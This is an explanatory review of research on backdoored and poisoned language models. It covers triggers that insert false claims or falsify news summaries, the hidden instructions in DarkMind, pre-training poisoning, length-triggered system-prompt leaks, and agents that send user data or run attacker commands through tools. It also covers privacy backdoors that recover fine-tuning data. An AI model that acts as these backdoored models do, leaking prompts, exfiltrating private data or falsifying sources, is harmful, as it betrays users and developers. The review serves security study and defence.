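Results differed enormously between models of about the same size. Qwen's figures were low, but a more conspicuous trigger at the start of the question reached 88.24% on the same model with 100 examples, so Qwen doesn't resist poisoning in general. In Li and colleagues' results for Qwen, two subtler rival methods scored 46.86% and 48.67%, slightly more than the 43.73% for their own method, *AutoBackdoor*, although they write that it beat both. Differences this small mean little with only 50 test questions.

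The scoring was generous because an answer passed if it named McDonald's, with a language model checking unclear cases to see whether the name appeared in a natural and meaningful context. Li and colleagues also describe the false answers as fluent and cite a quality score of just over 7 out of 10. But that score comes from ordinary questions without the trigger, so it doesn't measure the quality of the false answers.

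It is also doubtful that the models acquired anything like a belief. All the attack tests used questions that contained the trigger, and nobody asked the poisoned models what McDonald's sells or which companies compete with it. A model that adds one name to a list of AI companies may have learned only to associate a phrase with a name, and it might describe the same company correctly in another answer. In a related test on medical misinformation, Li and colleagues report success rates of 86.5% with 100 poisoned examples and 98.2% with 200. That might satisfy an attacker, since a single false medical answer can do harm even if the model would not repeat it in other contexts. The next section covers attempts to plant beliefs during pre-training.

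### Summarisers poisoned without a trigger

Thota and Nilizadeh have studied poisoned summaries more directly than anyone else discussed here, but their attacks have no trigger. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024), they fine-tuned three summarisers, BART, T5 and Pegasus, on 2,000 examples each. To poison the data, they estimated which training examples most influenced a model's predictions, then replaced the summaries in those examples with versions that reversed the sentiment or contained toxic language.

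They also tested whether poison chosen for one model would work on another. The table shows how often the second model's summaries reversed the sentiment of the source. Each range covers six pairings of models.

| Share of training data poisoned | News summaries reversed | Summaries of scientific papers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18–59% | 6–13% |
| 20% | 64–80% | 34–64% |
| 30% | 83–89% | 75–81% |
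| 50% | 88–94% | 84–88% |

Toxic summaries had a weaker effect on sentiment, reversing it in less than 8% of news summaries at 20% poison. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest this is because the toxic text came at the end of an otherwise unchanged summary. At 15% poison and above, though, the summaries the models wrote had average toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.7 out of 1, similar to the 0.68 of the poisoned training summaries.

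Reversing the sentiment of a news report usually means falsifying it. In an example from their 2026 work, a summariser trained on data that was 10% poison receives an article about an earthquake in Turkey that killed at least 47 people and left survivors outdoors overnight in freezing temperatures. The summariser calls the earthquake minor, leaves out the deaths and writes that thousands of people are enjoying "outdoor camping experiences". Anyone who had seen another report of the earthquake would know that the summary was false.

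Thota and Nilizadeh's 2026 work adds two subtler attacks. In the first, which they call factual distortion, a commercial language model rewrites each chosen training summary to change a single fact, keeping the wording and length nearly the same. It changes a name, organisation, place or date, or a number if there is nothing else to change. In the second, representational bias, the model changes how a summary portrays a demographic group, for instance by giving leading roles to men more often. They used nine models and six datasets of news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers.

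The training data for factual distortion is exactly what an attacker would want for factual substitution, except that it lacks a trigger. But Thota and Nilizadeh were testing defences, which later sections cover. They report how well they could find the poisoned data and undo its effects, but not how often the poisoned models got facts wrong. A model trained on such data might change one fact per summary, as its training examples do, or it might become less accurate in general, which would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to insert a particular lie.

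Poisoned models copied more from the source than clean models did. On a measure of how closely each summary sentence matches a sentence in the source, clean models scored between 0.59 and 0.71 and poisoned models between 0.77 and 0.90. Factual distortion was among the attacks with the largest effect. The measure compares the overall meaning of sentences, so a copied sentence with one wrong name would still score highly. The higher scores could therefore come from accurate copying or from copying that changes a detail.

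### Why the missing trigger matters

These experiments show that fine-tuning on altered summaries can make a summariser misrepresent its sources in fluent prose. They do not show whether a model can restrict this behaviour to articles containing a certain name and summarise the rest faithfully. Without that restriction, ordinary checks can expose the attack.

The absence of a trigger may also help explain why these attacks needed so much poisoned data. Jiang and colleagues took over a summariser with 1% poisoned data, whereas Thota and Nilizadeh saw only slight changes at 5% and needed about 30% to skew all three models strongly. A trigger lets a model fit the clean and poisoned data at once. Without one, the model is trained to summarise the same kind of article in conflicting ways. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs to falsify summaries, because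 the 30% attacks had no trigger and the 1% attack only made the model recite a fixed passage, which is much easier than altering a fact.

### The election scenario in *DarkMind*

*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing the full attack. In its scenario, a developer publishes a news summariser and wins users' trust with accurate summaries. During an election, the summariser begins to falsify politically sensitive stories, for example with claims about a candidate's health or integrity.

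Guo and colleagues offer this only as a motive for their research. Their experiments used eight sets of reasoning problems (five in arithmetic, two in common sense and one in manipulating letters) and a separate test of computer code. They didn't build the summariser or run any tests on news.

Unlike the others in this section, their attack targets customised chatbots, which people make by writing instructions for an existing model and publishing the result in an online store. A malicious developer hides extra instructions among the ordinary ones, directing the model to alter its reasoning if a certain word or symbol comes up while it works through a problem. The attack doesn't change the training data or the weights, so it is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning.

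Stronger models followed the hidden instructions more reliably. On the letter puzzles, the attack changed the answer as intended in 15.4% of triggered cases with GPT-3.5 and in 99.3% with OpenAI's o1. On one set of common-sense questions, the figures were 16.7% and 68.5%. Some of the arithmetic results are less informative because, for two of the three arithmetic attacks, any wrong answer counted as a success, including mistakes the model might have made anyway.

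The code test resembles factual substitution more than the reasoning problems do. Guo and colleagues made a chatbot that writes code for generating verification numbers. When its reasoning touched on security, it replaced a secure random-number function with a predictable one. In their example, the rest of the program is unchanged, so the code runs normally and looks fine to a casual reader. Using GPT-4o and 50 prompts over five runs, they report a score of 98.0% for how accurately the model recognised the trigger, with penalties for misses and false alarms. This score doesn't measure how often the model made the swap and left the rest of the program correct.

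### How much evidence is direct?

None of these studies provides direct evidence, which would require measuring how often a trigger makes a model change a fact in a news summary while leaving the rest accurate.

| Study | Trigger | Text | What the attack changes | What the success rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Summaries of news and bills; continued text | The whole summary | The planted passage appears |
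| Qiu and colleagues | Yes | News summaries and other tasks | Adds planted content | The planted content appears |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Answers about AI companies | Adds a false claim | The company's name appears |
| Thota and Nilizadeh, factual distortion | No | Summaries of news and other texts | One fact in each poisoned training summary | No rate given |
| Guo and colleagues, code test | Yes, in hidden instructions | Computer code | One function | The model recognises the trigger |

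Related work still gives fairly good reason to think a backdoor could falsify summaries. Thota and Nilizadeh had a commercial model change single facts in summaries, so an attacker can produce poisoned training examples cheaply. Virtual prompt injection (see the previous section) showed that a model can learn from poisoned examples to act as if it had a hidden instruction only when a chosen topic comes up. An attacker could combine the two by pairing articles about one company with altered summaries in the training data. The easiest version would probably make the same swap every time, such as replacing the company's name with a rival's, because the model would have to learn only one substitution instead of producing a new false fact for each article.

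The success rate may also be lower than the figures near 100% suggest. In a news article, the trigger may be one name among hundreds of words, and Jiang and colleagues found that a trigger at a random position in a long bill worked much less well. Li and colleagues trained a model to recommend accepting any scientific paper that contained a trigger sentence. The model recommended accepting only 8% of triggered papers when 10% of its training data was poisoned, and 56% when half was poisoned. They suspect that the length of the papers weakened the trigger.

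A backdoor that changes facts in news summaries when triggered is therefore plausible, and an attacker who can fine-tune a model and test it before release could probably build one. But we can't estimate from these studies how often it would succeed or how much poisoned data it would need. The 95.33% and 100% from *AutoBackdoor* are rates for inserting a company's name into an answer, so they don't measure how often a backdoor would change a fact in the news.

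## How can a backdoor reveal a prompt that was meant to stay private?

Copying a private prompt should be easier for a backdoored model than falsifying a summary, because the model only has to repeat text already in its input rather than invent something new.

### What an attacker could steal

A model's context is everything it can read when it answers: the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or stored notes the application adds. At the invented news site, the context is only fifty words of house rules and an article readers can already see, so a leak might embarrass the editors but would do little other harm.

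Other contexts contain much more. For *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected system prompts from commercial services. Some were about 4,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). These prompts can describe the tools a model may use, the steps it should follow and its safety rules. A context may also include personal information the user has typed.

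Developers often treat their system prompts as trade secrets. In *PLEAK*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that developers had hidden the system prompts of 3,945 of the 7,165 applications they examined (55%) on Poe, a platform where people publish customised chatbots. A rival who obtains the prompt can copy the application at almost no cost. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that system prompts reveal the exceptions to a model's safety rules. For example, an attacker who knows that a model answers dangerous questions in an "educational context" can claim to be a teacher.

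### Why a model can leak prompts it never saw in training

The attacker doesn't know what system prompt the victim will write, so the backdoor is useful only if the model learns a general rule. Let p be the private text and q′ a user's message that activates the trigger. For every p, the attacker wants:

B(p, q′) = p

When Jiang and colleagues made a summariser recite a medical passage, every poisoned example had the same target, but here the target changes with the prompt. The model could memorise each example separately, but a single rule to copy the context fits all of them. Ordinary text is full of quotations and repeated names, so the model can already copy, and the poison mainly has to connect this ability to the trigger.

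Research on clean models supports this explanation. As a language model writes, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) reports that attention can link the words of a prompt directly to the words of the output, and suggests this may be why leaked prompts are so accurate. Prompts familiar to the model also leaked more easily, so a convincing test of a backdoor needs prompts that the model couldn't have predicted.

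### Poisoning a model from the start

Most of the experiments covered so far poisoned an already trained model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned the pre-training data and trained their models from scratch. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of text, about 5% of the data for the open model OLMo.

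In the main experiments, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens, and were scattered through it at random. The hypothetical attacker, like the one in Hu and colleagues' study, can only add documents to the data. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chat models. The finished models would use a different format, so the attack could work only if the behaviour carried over to it.

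Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into assistants with ordinary post-training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, then trained them on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. They tested four attacks, each on its own set of models.

| Attack | Trigger | What the researchers measured | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that another model rated as highly improbable text | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
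| Repeat the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that the model copied | Above 1 billion weights, more than clean models leaked when asked |
| Obey harmful requests ("jailbreaking") | Yes | Share of unsafe answers | No measurable increase |
| Favour a product or a false fact ("belief manipulation") | No | How often the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite answer | Consistent increase for both products and facts |

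The gibberish attack left ordinary behaviour intact. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' text was as fluent as that of clean models.

### Measuring the leak

Zhang and colleagues scored each leak with the recall part of ROUGE-L, counting tokens instead of words:

leakage = (length of the longest shared series) ÷ (length of the prompt)

Suppose one of the news site's house rules is the ten-word sentence "Call every delay a schedule change and never quote passengers". If the model replies "I call every delay a schedule change", it has leaked six of the ten words, for a score of 0.6. A reply that contains the whole rule scores 1.0, even if a page of other text follows. Ordinary answers also share some words with the prompt, so a clean model's score isn't zero.

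An attacker can ask more than once, and the replies will differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues also took ten replies to each prompt and kept the highest score. If nine replies score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the best-of-ten leakage is 0.9. This somewhat overstates an attacker's success, since a real attacker has no copy of the prompt and can't be sure which reply is closest to it.

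For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave clean models a handwritten request to reveal the prompt, taken from *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). That paper also gives attackers a way to estimate how likely each reply is to be the real prompt. In models with more than 1 billion weights, the backdoor leaked more than the handwritten request, and its leakage rose faster with repeated attempts. In the smallest model, the handwritten request worked slightly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models learn such patterns more readily.

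However, the leaked text in these tests was the user's own instruction, not a system prompt. The trigger was in the same message as the text the model was supposed to repeat, so an attacker who typed that message would already know the text. An illustration in the paper shows a model revealing a secret from its system prompt, but the example is invented. The experiment shows that a model can learn from web text to copy its input on command. That makes it more likely that the same backdoor would reveal a developer's hidden instructions, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this.

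### The other three attacks

The belief manipulation attack tests false beliefs better than the McDonald's experiment in the previous section, because it used no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and wrote 50 questions about each pair. They used 40 questions per pair for the poison and kept ten for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, by at most about 25 percentage points.

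One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave an area for each state to support this. Texas is actually more than one and a half times as large. The model had learned more than a fixed sentence, but the test questions were about the same two things that the poisoned training data compared. The score also compares the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would write the false one.

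The jailbreaking attack failed, and the researchers eventually concluded that models poisoned at this rate hadn't reliably learned the behaviour. They had first thought that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but that fits the outputs less well, because the trigger still had a clear effect after safety training, often making the models produce incoherent text. Answering a harmful request coherently was probably too difficult for models with so little pre-training. Copying a prompt is much simpler, which may be why that backdoor worked at the same poisoning rate.

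The study's often-quoted lower figure, 0.001% of the pre-training data, applies only to the attack that makes a model produce gibberish. Because pre-training is expensive, Zhang and colleagues reduced the amount of poison only for that attack, which was their most effective. They didn't test whether poisoning less than 0.1% of the data could make a model leak prompts or repeat false claims. To poison 0.1%, an attacker would need 1 billion tokens for every trillion in the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is feasible, since well-timed edits to Wikipedia alone might reach 0.27% of OLMo's data.

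### A second team gets the same result

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the prompt-leaking and gibberish attacks in a newer version of OLMo. They ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run to save money. Their main model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens, with 0.1% prompt-leaking poison and 0.01% gibberish poison. Each attack had its own trigger.

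Both backdoors worked in the same model. The trigger made the model leak a much larger share of its prompts, and without the trigger it behaved much like a clean model. The ten experiments together barely affected its general ability. It answered 55.15% of a set of test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk also looked for signs that the experiments had influenced one another and found none.

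The prompt-leaking attack still worked in a model with only 179 million weights. This is consistent with the weak result from Zhang and colleagues' smallest model, because Bordt and Pawelczyk compared triggered prompts with untriggered ones, which is an easier test for a backdoor than outperforming a handwritten request.

They tested the models before any of the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Their results confirm that a model can learn this backdoor from data that is 0.1% poisoned, but not that the backdoor survives post-training.

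### A trigger that isn't in the words

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen and colleagues tested leaks of actual system prompts. The backdoor's length trigger can be a minimum, a range or one exact number of tokens. The researchers poisoned the training data with examples that paired ten common system prompts with ordinary requests long enough to activate the trigger, and with answers that repeated the system prompt.

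They then gave the model system prompts that it hadn't seen in training. A leak counted only if the reply contained the entire prompt, word for word, which is a much stricter standard than the leakage score. These are some of the results for a minimum length of 64 tokens:

| Input length in tokens | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leaks | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

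All these rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 tests at each length, but the trend is clear. Wen and colleagues also used random strings of characters as system prompts, after checking that the strings didn't appear on the web. The model reproduced them less reliably than natural prompts but still leaked most of them once the input was long enough. It couldn't have guessed these strings, so it must have copied them from its context.

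The table also shows that the model sometimes leaks its prompt when the input is slightly shorter than 64 tokens. Because 64 tokens is only about 50 words, many ordinary users would see the system prompt, and one of them would soon tell the developer. An attacker who intends to type the trigger would do better with a much higher threshold or an exact length. In tests on classifiers, exact lengths worked at least 96% of the time, but the attacker has to know how the victim's software formats text and splits it into tokens.

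The backdoor also partly survived further training. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, it still leaked its system prompt in about 40% of triggered cases.

### How the model detects length

Language models need information about word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Software therefore gives each token a position number. In many open models, attention depends mainly on the distance between two positions, not on the numbers themselves.

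Wen and colleagues investigated this with a simpler backdoor, which made Google's Gemma 3 model label any news article of at least 90 tokens as "World" news. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers:

- **Normal numbering:** the model chose "World" for 24.2% of the articles, about as often as that label is correct.
- **Adding 40 or 80 to every position:** the rate stayed at 24.2%. This leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.
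- **Doubling every position:** the rate rose to 81.7%.
- **Tripling every position:** the rate rose to 100%.

A 40-token article normally has positions 0 to 39. Tripling them puts the last token at 117, so the positions cover the range of an article well over 90 tokens long, although the text is the same. Doubling takes only some of the articles past 90, which fits the lower rate. Wen and colleagues report this test only for the backdoored model, so part of the increase could have occurred because the unusual numbering disrupted the model's processing.

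A second experiment avoids that problem by adding 50 filler tokens to 50-token articles and setting attention to ignore them. The model chose "World" 26.7% of the time with or without the filler, but always did so for real articles of 100 tokens. The input's total length, counting ignored tokens, therefore doesn't activate the backdoor.

They also checked whether each of the model's layers still held information about input length. In a clean model, this information faded towards the final layer as the model classified the topic. In the backdoored model, the final layer still separated long inputs from short ones perfectly. Together, these results are good evidence that the backdoor responds to the relative positions of the tokens that attention processes. The prompt-leaking version probably works the same way, but Wen and colleagues ran these tests only on the news classifier.

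### A conversation that sets off its own backdoor

Wen and colleagues trained a model with a "time bomb", their name for a backdoor that activates as a chat grows. Once the chat is long enough, the model writes a command that emails the conversation to an attacker.

| Conversation length in tokens | Conversations tested | Correct leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 17 |
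| 700 or more | 32 | 24 |

A leak counted as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the table doesn't show how often the model copied the whole conversation. The command may also never run, since an application might lack an email tool or ask the user for permission first. This is partly why Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), covered in the next section, studies leaks through tools in more detail.

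### Clean models leak too

An attacker may not need a backdoor to obtain a system prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* started with five handwritten requests, which extracted most of the prompts in a development set. Adding 100 paraphrases strengthened the attack, and the whole attack cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4.

Handwritten requests worked less well on real applications. When Hui and colleagues tried to recover the system prompts of 50 applications on Poe, earlier handwritten requests exactly recovered 20% of them. Requests that they found by automatic search, using a stand-in model, recovered 68%.

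Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent question 41 commercial models to extract their system prompts, with up to 20 attempts at each, and report that it succeeded with all of them. In a separate test, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code revealed its 6,973-token system prompt when they simply asked for it. Telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, while describing known attack methods in the prompt reduced it by 18.4%.

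The 100% success rate calls for some caution because Zheng and colleagues didn't have the true prompts for most of these models, so they counted an attack as successful if different requests produced similar text. A model that always invents the same prompt would pass this test. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer, so some of the text was likely invented. But the method can recover genuine prompts. For one part of Claude Code, the extracted text closely matched the meaning of a version that other people had recovered from the software itself.

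Li, Lin and colleagues ran an earlier extraction attack on 150 prompts of increasing complexity, and it recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when the application showed only the final answer, without the model's reasoning. They then built a stronger attack that recovers a prompt part by part, so longer prompts make extraction harder but don't prevent it.

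As with the ferry summaries, a high ROUGE score doesn't mean that a leaked prompt is right. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A supposed copy that tells the agent to refuse both tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a reworded version with the right meaning scores 27. The leakage score that Zhang and colleagues used has the same weakness, though this matters less when a backdoored model copies its prompt exactly.

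### What a backdoor adds

The evidence that a backdoor extracts more than a clever request is fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues made the only direct comparison among these studies, using small models and a handwritten request. On the chatbot platform Poe, automatically designed requests recovered more than three times as many prompts as handwritten ones, so a stronger request might have matched the backdoor. Wen and colleagues reached a 100% rate of exact leaks, but they didn't report how much their model would reveal on request without a backdoor.

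A backdoor also takes more preparation, because the attacker has to poison the training data in advance and then hope that a developer with a valuable prompt uses the resulting model. An attacker who only wants a public chatbot's system prompt will usually find it easier to ask the chatbot for it.

With a backdoor, the attacker's message can look innocent. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that estimates the risk that each message is an attempt to extract the system prompt. It works well on simple attempts but less well on attackers who adapt over several messages. A length trigger needs no request for the prompt, so such a detector would probably miss it. A filter on the model's output would be more useful, because the developer can search for the system prompt's text when a backdoor copies it word for word.

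A backdoor's other advantage over ordinary prompt extraction is that the attacker doesn't have to talk to the model. Extraction can show a user the system prompt, but not another person's conversation. A backdoor that activates during that person's chat could expose the conversation too, if the model has some way to send it out.

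## Can a poisoned model send private data to its attacker?

If a backdoor makes the invented news site's model print a reporter's private notes in a summary, the theft isn't complete until that text reaches the attacker. For that, the attacker needs one of three things:

- access to the model as a user
- a tool that lets the model contact the outside world, such as web search or email
- a copy of the model's weights after the victim has trained it on private data

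An attacker who can query a poisoned model as a user can extract its system prompt, but rarely another person's conversation. The model can send that conversation to the attacker through a tool. An attacker can also extract the private data on which a customer fine-tuned the model, either by querying the model or from its weights.

### How a tool completes the theft

To search the web, a model only writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. That software controls what the model can read and whom it can contact.

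Suppose the news site's developer gives the model one tool that opens reporters' notes and another that searches the web. A reporter asks about Tarnbeck Lines. The backdoored model opens the notes, which include a ship inspector's private phone number, and then sends a "search" containing the number to a server the attacker owns. It also answers the question properly, so the reporter notices nothing. The developer has allowed both kinds of request, but combining them leaks the number.

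In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Wuyang Zhang and Shichao Pei built an attack of this type, called Back-Reveal. It rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some field.
- The victim downloads the model and runs it as an agent.
- The agent can read stored information about the user, such as a name, location, contact details and past conversations.
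- The agent can also send requests to outside addresses without restriction, including a server that the attacker has disguised as a source of documentation.

Zhang and Pei argue that the last two are common among people who run open models themselves. A centrally hosted service that lets its agents contact only approved addresses is less exposed.

The attack targeted three groups of users: people who stream live video, carers of Alzheimer's patients and students of AI. Each trigger was semantic, a combination of one to five ordinary terms from the field, and a question activated the backdoor if it contained all of them in any position. Training took 125,000 poisoned examples per field. The attacker does the fine-tuning himself and can use as many as he likes, though that would be an enormous number to slip into someone else's dataset.

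Zhang and Pei tested 1,000 triggered questions for each combination of model, field and trigger length, and 5,000 general questions to see how often the backdoor activated by mistake.

| Model | Attack success rate | Mistaken activation, one-term triggers | Mistaken activation, longer triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 94.3–98.2% | 1.2% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion weights | 95.2–98.6% | 1.0% | 0.1–0.3% |
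| gpt-oss, 20 billion weights | 96.2–98.8% | 0.8% | 0.1–0.2% |

Longer triggers worked slightly better and went off by mistake less often. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

An attack counted as successful if the model requested the stored user data and then sent a request to the attacker's server. This measures theft much better than whether a model displays a private prompt on a screen, but it doesn't show how much of the user's data the request to the server contained or whether the data were correct. All the data were synthetic, and the requests ran in a closed test environment.

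### Filters that look in the wrong direction

Zhang and Pei tried three protections. Rerankers sort search results by relevance and keep only the top few. NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, two widely available filters, look for malicious instructions in the results that remain. All three inspect what the outside server returns, after the user's data have already been sent to it.

The filters could still limit further theft, since the attacker's server can use its replies to draw more information out of the user. Replies that openly asked for personal details got past the reranker and NeMo Guardrails 40.3% of the time, and past the reranker and LLM Guard 27.1% of the time. Replies that only hinted at the wanted details got through 86.7% and 81.2% of the time, respectively. Harmless, relevant replies almost always got through, and they are enough for an attacker who wants only the data already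 stolen.

Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation would give the attacker about 7.8 of the 10 items in a user's profile. They call this an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering and keeps the trigger active. If each turn has only a 50% chance of continuing this way, their estimate falls to 2.6 items. Both figures come from multiplying success rates, not from measuring real conversations. They also don't quite match the published formula, which counts two items per successful turn and stops at the first failure. With the measured rates, that formula gives about 5 to 6.5 items for a fully cooperative user.

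Zhang and Pei think protections on outgoing requests would work. They suggest restricting the agent to approved addresses, checking requests for text taken from stored user data, and requiring special permission for any task that both reads private memory and contacts the outside world. They didn't test any of these.

### Coding agents can run the attacker's commands

A coding agent has broader permissions than an assistant that searches the web. It can usually open a project's files, run commands and download software. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about what a poisoned model could do with these permissions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. *Microsoft researchers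 demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate Microsoft project, Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by making small changes to the weights, without retraining. When the trigger appears, the agent executes the attacker's command.

An attacker who can run commands on a machine (remote code execution) can generally read whatever the agent can read, including passwords that programmers keep in project files. If the machine has a network connection, the attacker can also send that data out. A success rate for running commands can overstate how often an attacker could steal data, because some machines have no secrets or no way to send them.

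*Kerkoporta* (2026) tests data theft by 4-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight backdoored models running inside existing coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker can instead choose to have the model delete the project or open remote access to the machine.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) summarises two other attacks and how often they succeeded. In the first, the security company ProjectDiscovery trained a 7-billion-weight model for less than $50. When a prompt contained a trigger phrase, the model made Codex run a program that sent the project's stored passwords to the attacker. ProjectDiscovery reported that this worked every time and never happened on clean prompts. In the second, SilentCall, the trigger is the date. From a chosen year onward, the agent does its normal work but also makes a request that steals login details, which it did in at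 least 99.6% of triggered cases. Its visible answers never mentioned the theft, but monitoring its tool requests could catch it.

The self-activating backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* had a lower rate than these, but it had to copy each conversation into an email. A short command that collects a file is the same every time and much easier to learn. Blocking web traffic may not be enough to prevent such thefts, since Haryati and Zychlinski got a tampered model to leak a stored secret from an environment where web traffic was blocked.

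### Reading a customer's data out of the weights

An agent can steal only what it can read while it is running, but an attacker can also target the data a customer uses to fine-tune a model. A hospital might download a general model and train it on patients' questions, or the news site might train one on years of correspondence with its sources. Training changes the model's weights, and a malicious model maker can prepare the original weights so that these changes preserve the customer's data.

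Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how a model could store individual training examples almost exactly. Their method uses single units of the model, each of which computes a number h from a list of input numbers x:

h = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each input number, and b sets how large the weighted sum must be before the unit becomes active. When an example activates the unit, a training step changes w and b as follows, where k is a number that depends on the model's error:

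- change in w = k × x
- change in b = k

Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the customer's data. If x is (3, 5) and k is −0.2, then w changes by (−0.6, −1.0) and b by −0.2, so dividing gives (3, 5). The attacker made the original model, so he knows the starting values and can calculate the changes from a copy of the finished model.

This works only if exactly one example has changed the unit. Fine-tuning involves thousands of steps, and later examples would normally mix with the first. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed each unit so that the step that captures an example also makes the unit inactive for all later examples. Later training then doesn't change the stored copy.

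A unit closes reliably only if the model gives the wrong answer for the example it catches. In a task with C categories, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 − 1/C, or 98% with 50 categories. A unit that stays open keeps changing and can ruin the whole model, so the researchers used fewer units than there were categories. They reported results from runs in which the model remained useful, reasoning that a customer whose training failed would try again.

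Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks from ViT, an image model, and BERT, an early language model. The recovered images were grey but recognisable. Some of the questions used to train BERT were recovered word for word, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", and others had stray words at the end. The backdoor lowered accuracy somewhat, but they suggest that an attacker could make up for this by releasing a larger model.

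The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, which a customer may never publish. Without the weights, Feng and Tramèr recovered training images only from a small, simple model, and needed up to 10,000 queries. They also assumed that the customer retrains all the weights to sort inputs into categories. They didn't test methods that train only a small set of added weights, or models that write free text.

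An attacker could answer a narrower question, whether a particular record was in the training data, with queries alone. Feng and Tramèr could prepare a model to reveal this with certainty for a record chosen in advance. A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), found that poisoning a base model makes guesses about a record's presence much more precise, including for models that write text. Merely confirming that a person's record is in the dataset can be a serious leak, for instance if every record belongs to a patient with the same disease.

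### Asking a fine-tuned model for its training questions

A year later, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker no longer needed the weights to recover large amounts of text. The attacker in this study is the model's maker, who can only send questions to the customer's fine-tuned model and read the answers.

Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to respond to a special request by repeating a question from its training data. The request includes the word the question should begin with. At this stage the model can repeat only questions from the maker's own data. But when the customer fine-tunes it, the model learns the customer's questions, and the same request starts to make it repeat those instead. In the experiments, over 99% of the customer's questions were absent from the maker's data, so the model can't have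 learned them before release.

The attack recovers the questions, not the answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that the questions are more valuable, because anyone who has them can get new answers from a powerful model. The questions can also contain personal details that the original users typed.

The experiments used four open models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of either general instructions or instructions with many questions about finance. When the attacker didn't know how the customer's questions began and had to try common opening words, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. With a complete list of the real opening words, it recovered 94.9% from the 32-billion-weight model. Larger models generally leaked more. The models' general performance stayed the same or improved slightly after the backdoor training.

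A model without a backdoor also leaks, but less. In one test of a 7-billion-weight model, the special request recovered 9.1% of the questions from a clean model after fine-tuning and 39.6% from a backdoored one.

The recovery rate counts the real questions that appear anywhere among the attacker's collected replies, so even at the highest rates, most replies may not be genuine. The attacker collects 2,000 replies for each opening word, or up to 100,000 for the 50 most common words. Even when the attacker knew the opening words, the average reply scored only 20% to 50% on the researchers' measure of how long a reply stays identical to a real question from the first word. Repeated replies are more likely to be real, which helps the attacker choose which ones to trust. A service that limits or reviews its users' queries might notice so many requests.

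The attack depends on a setting in the fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which makes it memorise both. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that this setting was the default in several popular packages. A customer who trains the model to predict only the answers should be much safer, because the backdoor can retrieve only what the model has memorised.

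Other defences did less well. Fine-tuning for longer could make the leak worse, because the model learned the customer's questions better. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful. Feng and Tramèr had already found that when this protection was weak, the measured leak from a backdoored model came close to the theoretical maximum, although many developers assume that real leaks will be far smaller.

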